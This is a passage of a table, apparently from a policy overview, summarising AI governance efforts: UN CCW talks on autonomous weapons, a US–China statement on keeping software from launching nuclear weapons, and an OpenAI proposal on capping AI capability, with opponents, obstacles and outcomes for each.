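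| Autonomous weapons (CCW) | Attacks without human control | Russia and the United States; existing law is enough | Military interest, helped by the consensus rule | No treaty negotiations, only an undefined "instrument" |
| US–China nuclear statement | Software's power to launch nuclear weapons | Neither government | None | Affirmed in November 2024, with no inspections |
| OpenAI's proposal | How far AI may exceed human ability | Anthropic doubts the measure but offers to collaborate | Technical disagreement | No agreement yet |
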